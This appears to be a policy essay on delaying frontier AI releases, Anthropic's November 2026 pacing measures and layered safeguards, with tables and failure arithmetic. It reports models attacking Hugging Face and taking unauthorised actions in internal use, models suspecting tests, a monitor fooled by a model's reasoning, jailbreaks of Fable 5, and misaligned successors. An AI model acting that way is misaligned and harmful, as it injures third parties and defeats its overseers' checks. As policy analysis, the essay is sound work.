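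If all five are true, a delay does little about the main danger and leaves people less prepared for it. The author guesses that giving the model to selected partners misses most of the benefits of a public release, so it does not solve this problem.

A simple calculation shows how the fourth premise depends on the speed of research. If the public gets every model *d* months after the company does, and the company makes *s* months of ordinary progress in each calendar month, the gap in months of ordinary progress is

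gap = s × d

At the ordinary pace of research, a four-month delay in release leaves the public four months of progress behind the company. If AI doubles that pace, the same delay leaves the public behind by what would ordinarily be eight months of progress. If the company instead halves its pace, the gap is only two months. The author therefore objects to delay on its own but not to delay combined with slower development.

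The author considers the delay in releasing Claude Mythos needless and would have released it soon after training. He or she counts four months of internal use without a public release, although the comparable Fable 5 was briefly public in June. In a footnote, the author proposes that companies release models that can nearly automate AI research to the public before using them for that research, which would reverse the usual order. Anthropic made a small move in that direction in November 2026, when it announced a 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research.

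The second premise matters most and has the least evidence. *AI 2027* illustrates it with an AI system that builds a misaligned successor, but a scenario by the same group cannot confirm the premise. The little evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic reports that biased reasoning has become less common over successive models, so people can still reduce a fault from one generation to the next. But the company could not find a single root cause of the fault in Mythos 5, and people were still directing the research.

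The fourth premise conflates access to a model with knowledge about it. The public learned about the agents' behaviour from Hugging Face, the companies' reports and the METR and Redwood investigation. Ordinary customers would probably not have discovered it, since Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely outside hacking tasks and its public models have safeguards that would block it. A company could therefore withhold a model and still publish what it can do and how it behaves, which is close to what METR recommended. Outsiders would still lack the practical benefits of using the model, but the delay would be much less secretive.

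### What the author concedes

The author accepts that once models pose a real risk of catastrophic misuse, delaying their release probably reduces misuse in the short term, but thinks Mythos-class models do not yet pose much of that risk. Over roughly one to five years, the effect of delay is unclear, because releasing models step by step helps people learn about the risks and lets more of them work on defences. In the longer run, the main dangers may come from technologies that don't exist yet, and the author thinks a society with wide access to AI would probably handle those better.

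A company could keep its public models permanently behind the frontier so that defenders with early access always had the advantage. The author thinks this may be the best strategy against misuse, but considers it expensive and fragile. If the company or a rival later released a much stronger model all at once, the public would face a larger jump in capability than with gradual releases.

The author concedes that public release speeds up the whole field and shrinks the leader's advantage, because rivals can use a public model for their own AI research or train their models on its answers. The author calls this "plausibly the biggest downside". Safeguards that block the use of a model for advanced AI research might help, but they would also block some of the independent safety researchers who are supposed to benefit from release.

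### Time to patch

A few months of delay can let defenders fix flaws before attackers get a model that finds them. For software, this is the best reply to the case against delay, and Project Glasswing gives it some support. However, maintainers fixed open-source flaws much more slowly than Anthropic found them, and a longer delay does not by itself make them work faster.

The benefit of a delay also goes mainly to the defenders a company has chosen. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme only after OpenAI's own models had attacked it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". He is not neutral, because his company earns its money from openly shared models, but it was also a victim that had been left out of the programme.

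A short delay for patching seems compatible with the AI Futures argument. A three- or four-week wait adds little to the gap between the company and the public, unless research is moving extremely fast. The argument is stronger against an open-ended delay like the one for Mythos Preview.

Current misuse of AI also does not seem to depend much on the strongest models. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) describes abuse of its services between December 2025 and August 2026, and the cases involve its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The stronger class may be absent from these cases because Anthropic withheld it and then guarded it closely, or because criminals did not need it. These explanations have opposite implications for the value of delay, and we cannot tell from the cases alone which is right.

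### Harm that nobody can repair

The patching argument depends on people being able to fix what an attacker would exploit. Nobody can quickly patch human immune systems against a new pathogen, because vaccines take time to develop and distribute. Learning from experience, the author's main reason for gradual release, is also a poor method when the first failure could be a pandemic.

The author accepts that attackers probably have a bigger advantage in biology than in computer security, but argues that refusals are easier to use in biology because they do less harm to defenders. This works fairly well for a hosted service. Anthropic took this approach with Fable 5, sending most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model so that it could release Fable 5's other abilities without waiting. The approach does not work for open weights, and would also fail if someone found a universal jailbreak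 for biology. So the case against delay is weakest for a model with dangerous biological abilities and no reliable way to withhold them separately.

### Whether delay slows development

A company that cannot sell a model may have less money to train the next one. A government that has learned to delay releases may go on to regulate training. If so, delaying release would be a first step towards what the author actually wants. The author finds this "very possible" and asks people who support delay for this reason to admit it.

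A company that is barred from selling its best model might instead develop the next one faster, because computers that are not serving customers are free for research. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally throughout the months it withheld the model from the public.

The pauses in 2026 only weakly support the reply. OpenAI halted training runs after the Hugging Face attack and in response to the abilities of its unreleased model Astra. Anthropic paused external hacking evaluations and some training after its own incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Development slowed because of what the models did or could do inside the companies, not because a release had been delayed.

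The incidents also weaken one of the post's policy conclusions. The post warns that making developers liable for serious harm could delay public releases without affecting internal use, on the grounds that internal use does no direct harm. Within weeks, internal use had directly harmed Hugging Face and several other organisations. Liability for a model's actions against third parties, as in the draft SAFE AI Act, would give a company a reason to be careful in its own tests, whatever it decided about release.

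### The facts that would decide it

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how to weigh a pandemic next year against an AI takeover later. Much of it depends on facts that people could find out.

| Question | Answer that favours delay | Answer that favours early release | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do a model's faults carry over to models it helps build? | Rarely, or people can correct them | Often, and they are hard to detect | Anthropic reduced one fault over several models, with people still directing the research |
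| How far does internal research advance during a delay? | Little | Several months of ordinary progress | Companies publish only rough estimates |
| How much harm does a guarded public release add in its first months? | A lot, or harm that nobody can repair | Little beyond what existing models allow | Known criminal cases mostly involve weaker or open models |
| How many fixes do users install during a delay? | Most of the important ones | Few | Counts of flaws and patches, but not of installations |
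| Does a delayed release slow the company's research? | Yes | No, or it speeds research up | Pauses followed internal incidents and warnings about ability, not delayed releases |

The first question is the hardest, because by the time AI does all of a company's research, it may be too late to act on the answer. The last question would be fairly easy to study, because a company knows how much computing power it gave to research before, during and after a delay. An outside auditor could compare the figures without learning what the research was about.

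## Anthropic's November 2026 measures and the argument for several layers of protection

The case against delaying release is strongest when a company withholds a model from the public but keeps using it for research. In November 2026 Anthropic restricted training, release and internal use at the same time. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the restrictions on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), eleven days after the company's shares began trading.

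### The measures and the dangers they address

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to improve the security of its weights and the alignment of its models first. The threats are theft of the weights and harmful action by the model itself, and both begin before release. No security incident prompted the decision, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

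Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models because it found its misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models. The pause addresses misuse by outsiders, such as criminals who want help with a cyberattack. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, treats the release pause as also lasting six weeks. But in the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei says the release pause will last until the classifiers improve, and gives no date.

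Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. The danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors, in the extreme case without human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks that AI may soon be capable of this and that no company should do it. He proposes a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. Anthropic calls its own shorter wait an experiment.

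The company also took smaller steps. It limited staff use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now have evaluators inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's.

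### Can anyone check the end conditions?

| Measure | What ends it | What an outsider would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety and security, in January at the earliest | A list of required results, and records of how the company used its computers |
| Pause in general release | The misuse classifiers reach the standard Anthropic wants | The test and the pass mark |
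| Wait before capabilities research | 14 days pass | The date training ended, and logs of the model's work |

The 14-day wait is the easiest measure to check because it ends on a specific date. But someone still has to decide which models advance the frontier and which research aims at new capabilities. If a new model finds a bug in the software Anthropic uses for all its training, fixing it helps both safety and capabilities research. Anthropic could also keep refining a model for weeks before declaring its training finished, though this would delay its own use of the model.

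Outsiders could confirm that the pretraining delay happened but not that it achieved its purpose. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. The embedded evaluators could answer this question using the company's computing records. METR has already used internal data and staff interviews to estimate that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But evaluators can't tell whether the security and alignment work is sufficient unless Anthropic specifies the result it requires.

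The release pause has the same weakness as the decision to withhold Mythos Preview. Anthropic says its classifiers must improve but doesn't say by how much. The company could borrow a measurable threshold from existing work. For example, it could promise to resume releases once an independent team with a fixed budget fails to find a jailbreak above a chosen level on Anthropic's severity scale. People would know what Anthropic had promised, even if they argued about the budget and the level.

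None of the three measures was in Anthropic's written safety framework when they became public. On 2 December Anthropic still listed the 8 July version as current. Amodei said he hoped to formalise the measures over time. California can fine a developer for violating its own framework, but that rule probably doesn't cover a promise in an essay. Until Anthropic writes the measures into its framework, it can change them more easily than it could change a published threshold.

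### How much time the measures gain

In Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), the AI Futures Project uses its forecasting model to estimate that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because research continues in the meantime. The forecasters think this is a slight underestimate. They expect more from the 14-day wait if Anthropic keeps it up, since it applies to every new model.

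*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person).

| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
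| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The gains are modest because a company can continue research with its previous model, which is only slightly weaker. In September Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By Gould and Bostock's figures, each day of waiting gains about 2.6 days in the 14-day case and 2.1 days in the 60-day case. If longer waits don't gain more per day, a company would have to wait at least 174 days after every model to gain a full year. Both sets of estimates depend on the same forecasting model, so their agreement does not independently confirm them.

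The 2-to-3-day estimate is a good reason to doubt that the training delay slows the race much, but it does not measure how much safer the next model will be. If Anthropic used the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the benefit could be large even though the model's abilities arrived almost on schedule. But if research hardly slows, a long release pause will still widen the gap between the company and the public, which is the concern raised in the case against delay.

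### The critics

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated that the 14-day waits would gain only 84 days in total, even on the generous assumptions that AI moves beyond human control after six more generations of models and that all progress stops during each wait. Häggström thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should stop, whatever its rivals do.

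Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. He calls six weeks a very substantial delay because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies described the same pressure in a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research.

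A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrated the dispute with invented numbers. Suppose rapid development has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic takes part and 60% if only its rivals continue. Stopping alone then looks like a bad bet. But the comparison leaves out the possibility that a halt would persuade the others. If it persuaded everyone to stop, and that guaranteed a good outcome, stopping would be better whenever the chance of persuasion exceeded 50%:

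0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

The disagreement is therefore partly about how rivals and governments would react, which nobody has tested. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and governments to negotiate a slowdown with China. They think making the risk very low would take many years, far longer than the US lead.

Other critics doubt that Anthropic should set the pace. After Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should regulate itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the November announcement, so investors apparently did not expect the delays to hurt the company much, though other news may have contributed. In October, Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected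 that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would arguably make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release. In November, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block both releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk. The text of any bill Anthropic now supports will be better evidence of its position than either of Amodei's essays.

### Why control of release is not enough

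The November measures fit a wider argument that release control should be one safety measure among several. The argument has four premises:

1. Tests miss abilities and behaviour. Anthropic's short review of Mythos Preview before internal use missed its worst behaviour, and newer models often suspect that they are in a test.
2. Safeguards fail. The UK AI Security Institute needed only days to get a jailbreak of Fable 5 working on long tasks.
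3. Substitutes spread. Attackers can increasingly use open models or buy resold access.
4. Some harm comes before release, as Hugging Face learned in July.

Substitute models and harm before release are stronger reasons for adding other kinds of protection than flaws in tests and safeguards. Companies could work on improving tests and safeguards, but the other two problems would remain even if a company made every release decision perfectly. The argument about substitutes is weaker for the most advanced abilities, where open models are still well behind.

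Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues develop a broader version of this argument in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI ability that has spread to a given extent. They argue that controlling who has a model becomes less feasible as more developers can build one, and that such control also prevents beneficial uses.

Bernardi and colleagues describe three kinds of adaptation. Avoidance makes harmful use less likely, defence keeps harmful use from doing damage, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. Against ransomware, police can arrest the gangs, companies can install security updates, and hospitals can keep backups of their records. These measures help whichever model the criminals used. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI models, so their argument does not support a company that wants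 to drop its release rules.

In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner argued that governments should prepare during the "adaptation buffer", the period after a dangerous ability first appears and before it becomes widely available. Project Glasswing was an attempt to use this period, but its slow progress on open-source software suggests that a buffer helps only as far as people manage to use it.

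Narayanan and Kapoor went further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), arguing that policies restricting powerful AI to a few organisations can make society less resilient because they concentrate power and create single points of failure. This is a good objection to relying on a handful of companies indefinitely, but it is less persuasive against a few months of restricted access, especially for biological abilities, where one failure could kill very many people.

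### What the other layers can stop

| Layer | What it can stop | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Security of weights | Theft by criminals and, if strong enough, some states | Misuse through ordinary accounts, or a rival's equivalent model |
| Limits on internal use | Break-ins during tests, sabotage, misuse by staff | Anything done with another developer's model |
| Monitoring after release | Repeated misuse of a hosted service | Misuse of downloaded weights, or harm done before anyone notices |
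| Patching | Attacks on known flaws, with any model or none | Attacks on unknown flaws, most fraud, or systems whose owners don't update |
| Biological supply screening | Purchases of dangerous genetic material | Purchases from suppliers that do not screen, or weapons made another way |
| Incident reporting | Repetition of a failure elsewhere | The first occurrence, or incidents the company never detects |
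| Liability | Carelessness by a company that courts can reach | Harm too large for the company to pay for, or crimes by people nobody can find |

Screening is especially valuable for biological risks, where there is no quick patch. When a customer orders synthetic DNA, the supplier compares the sequence with known dangerous ones and, if it finds a match, checks who the customer is and why they want it. This makes it harder to turn a written plan into a physical weapon, even if the customer made the plan with an unrestricted open model. Amodei therefore combined classifiers with gene-synthesis screening and biological defences in *The Adolescence of Technology*.

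AI can also weaken the screening. In *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening against Generative Protein Design Tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign harmful proteins so that their genetic sequences were less similar to the originals, and some screening software missed many of them. The researchers and suppliers improved the software, which then caught most of the redesigned sequences but not all. Suppliers will have to keep updating their software as models improve, just as developers update their classifiers.

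Incident reporting has already proved useful within the industry. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to discover break-ins by its own models. Amodei wants the law to require public disclosure of serious incidents, and the United States and China have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents to each other. However, companies can report only the incidents they detect.

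Liability gives a company a financial reason to look for dangers that no regulator has listed. Amodei wrote that AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that complying with an AI law should not protect them from lawsuits. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed but added that liability alone is not enough. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can pay for the harm from a data breach, but no company could pay for a pandemic, so the threat of a lawsuit gives too little incentive to prevent the worst cases.

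### The arithmetic of shared failure

Several imperfect layers can give excellent protection if they fail independently. Suppose each of three layers stops 90% of attempts at serious harm. The share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. Now suppose that in 5% of cases something defeats all three layers at once, and that they work independently in the other 95%. The share that gets through becomes

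0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

or about 5.1%, which is 51 times as much. Nearly all the remaining harm comes from the shared failure.

Testing each layer separately would not reveal the problem. Each layer now lets through 14.5% of attempts (5% plus a tenth of the remaining 95%). An evaluator who measured the three rates and assumed they were independent would cube 0.145 and predict that only 0.3% of attempts get through all three layers. The true figure is about 17 times as high. A testing team would discover this only by attacking all the layers together, as a real adversary would.

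The arithmetic also shows that when a company or government adds another layer, a weaker one that fails for different reasons can reduce the total more than a stronger one that shares the existing layers' weakness. A fourth layer that stops 90% of ordinary attempts but has the same weakness reduces the total only from 5.1% to 5.0%. One that stops only half of all attempts, including half of those that defeat the other three, reduces it to about 2.5%.

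Many of the protections on a hosted model can fail at once if someone steals the weights. The thief escapes the classifiers, monitoring and account bans, and can retrain the model to remove its refusals. DNA screening and patched software still work against that thief. Monitoring can also fail at the same time as the model if the monitor accepts the model's mistaken reasoning, as in the Mythos 5 case.

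The November measures also share a weakness, because Anthropic decides when each one ends. If commercial pressure led the company to relax its standards, it could resume training, release models and drop the 14-day wait in the same week. Embedded evaluators reduce this danger if they can publish what they find, and a law would reduce it further. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* accepts that transparency alone is no longer enough and that governments need a larger role.

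The 5% figure is only an illustration. Nobody has measured how often real protections fail together, and the most skilled attackers are probably the most likely to defeat them all. If these attackers also do the most damage, 5% of attempts could account for much more than 5% of the harm.

### The case for keeping release control first

Opponents of the layered argument can reply that release is the only point a developer or regulator can firmly control. One company makes the decision on a known date, and a government knows which company to contact. The US government got Fable 5 taken offline within a day. Patching, by contrast, depends on thousands of maintainers and on everyone who has to install the updates, and screening depends on suppliers in many countries.

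This argument is strong for hosted models from companies that obey the law. It applies much less to open models from other countries, which no single government can withdraw, and not at all to harm during internal tests. A regulator could extend its control by acting earlier. Amodei suggests that a federal centre could have the power to pause training or deployment when a model's abilities have outgrown its safeguards. He prefers this to limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research, because the threat of a pause rewards them for building better safeguards. Lifland and colleagues prefer the limit. They support giving the government power to block models, but expect disputes about risk because the science of assessing it is still immature. Inspectors could at least measure computing power.

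Opponents also object that the other layers are too immature to rely on, and that calling release control "one among several" can excuse doing it badly. Each company could assume that someone else's protection will catch what its own misses. The table shows why this matters, assuming three layers that fail independently.

| Strength of the other two layers | Harm that gets through if release control stops 90% | If release control stops only 50% |
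|---|---|---|
| Each stops 90% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Each stops 20% | 6.4% | 32% |

Loosening a company's release rule adds little harm if the other layers are strong, but lets through an additional quarter of all attempts if they are weak. Nobody has shown that patching or screening stops close to 90% of serious attempts, so a developer cannot yet use them to justify weaker tests or safeguards. A defensible rule would let the developer relax release control only after an independent test had measured what share of attempts the other layers stop, including when an attacker tries to defeat them all at once.
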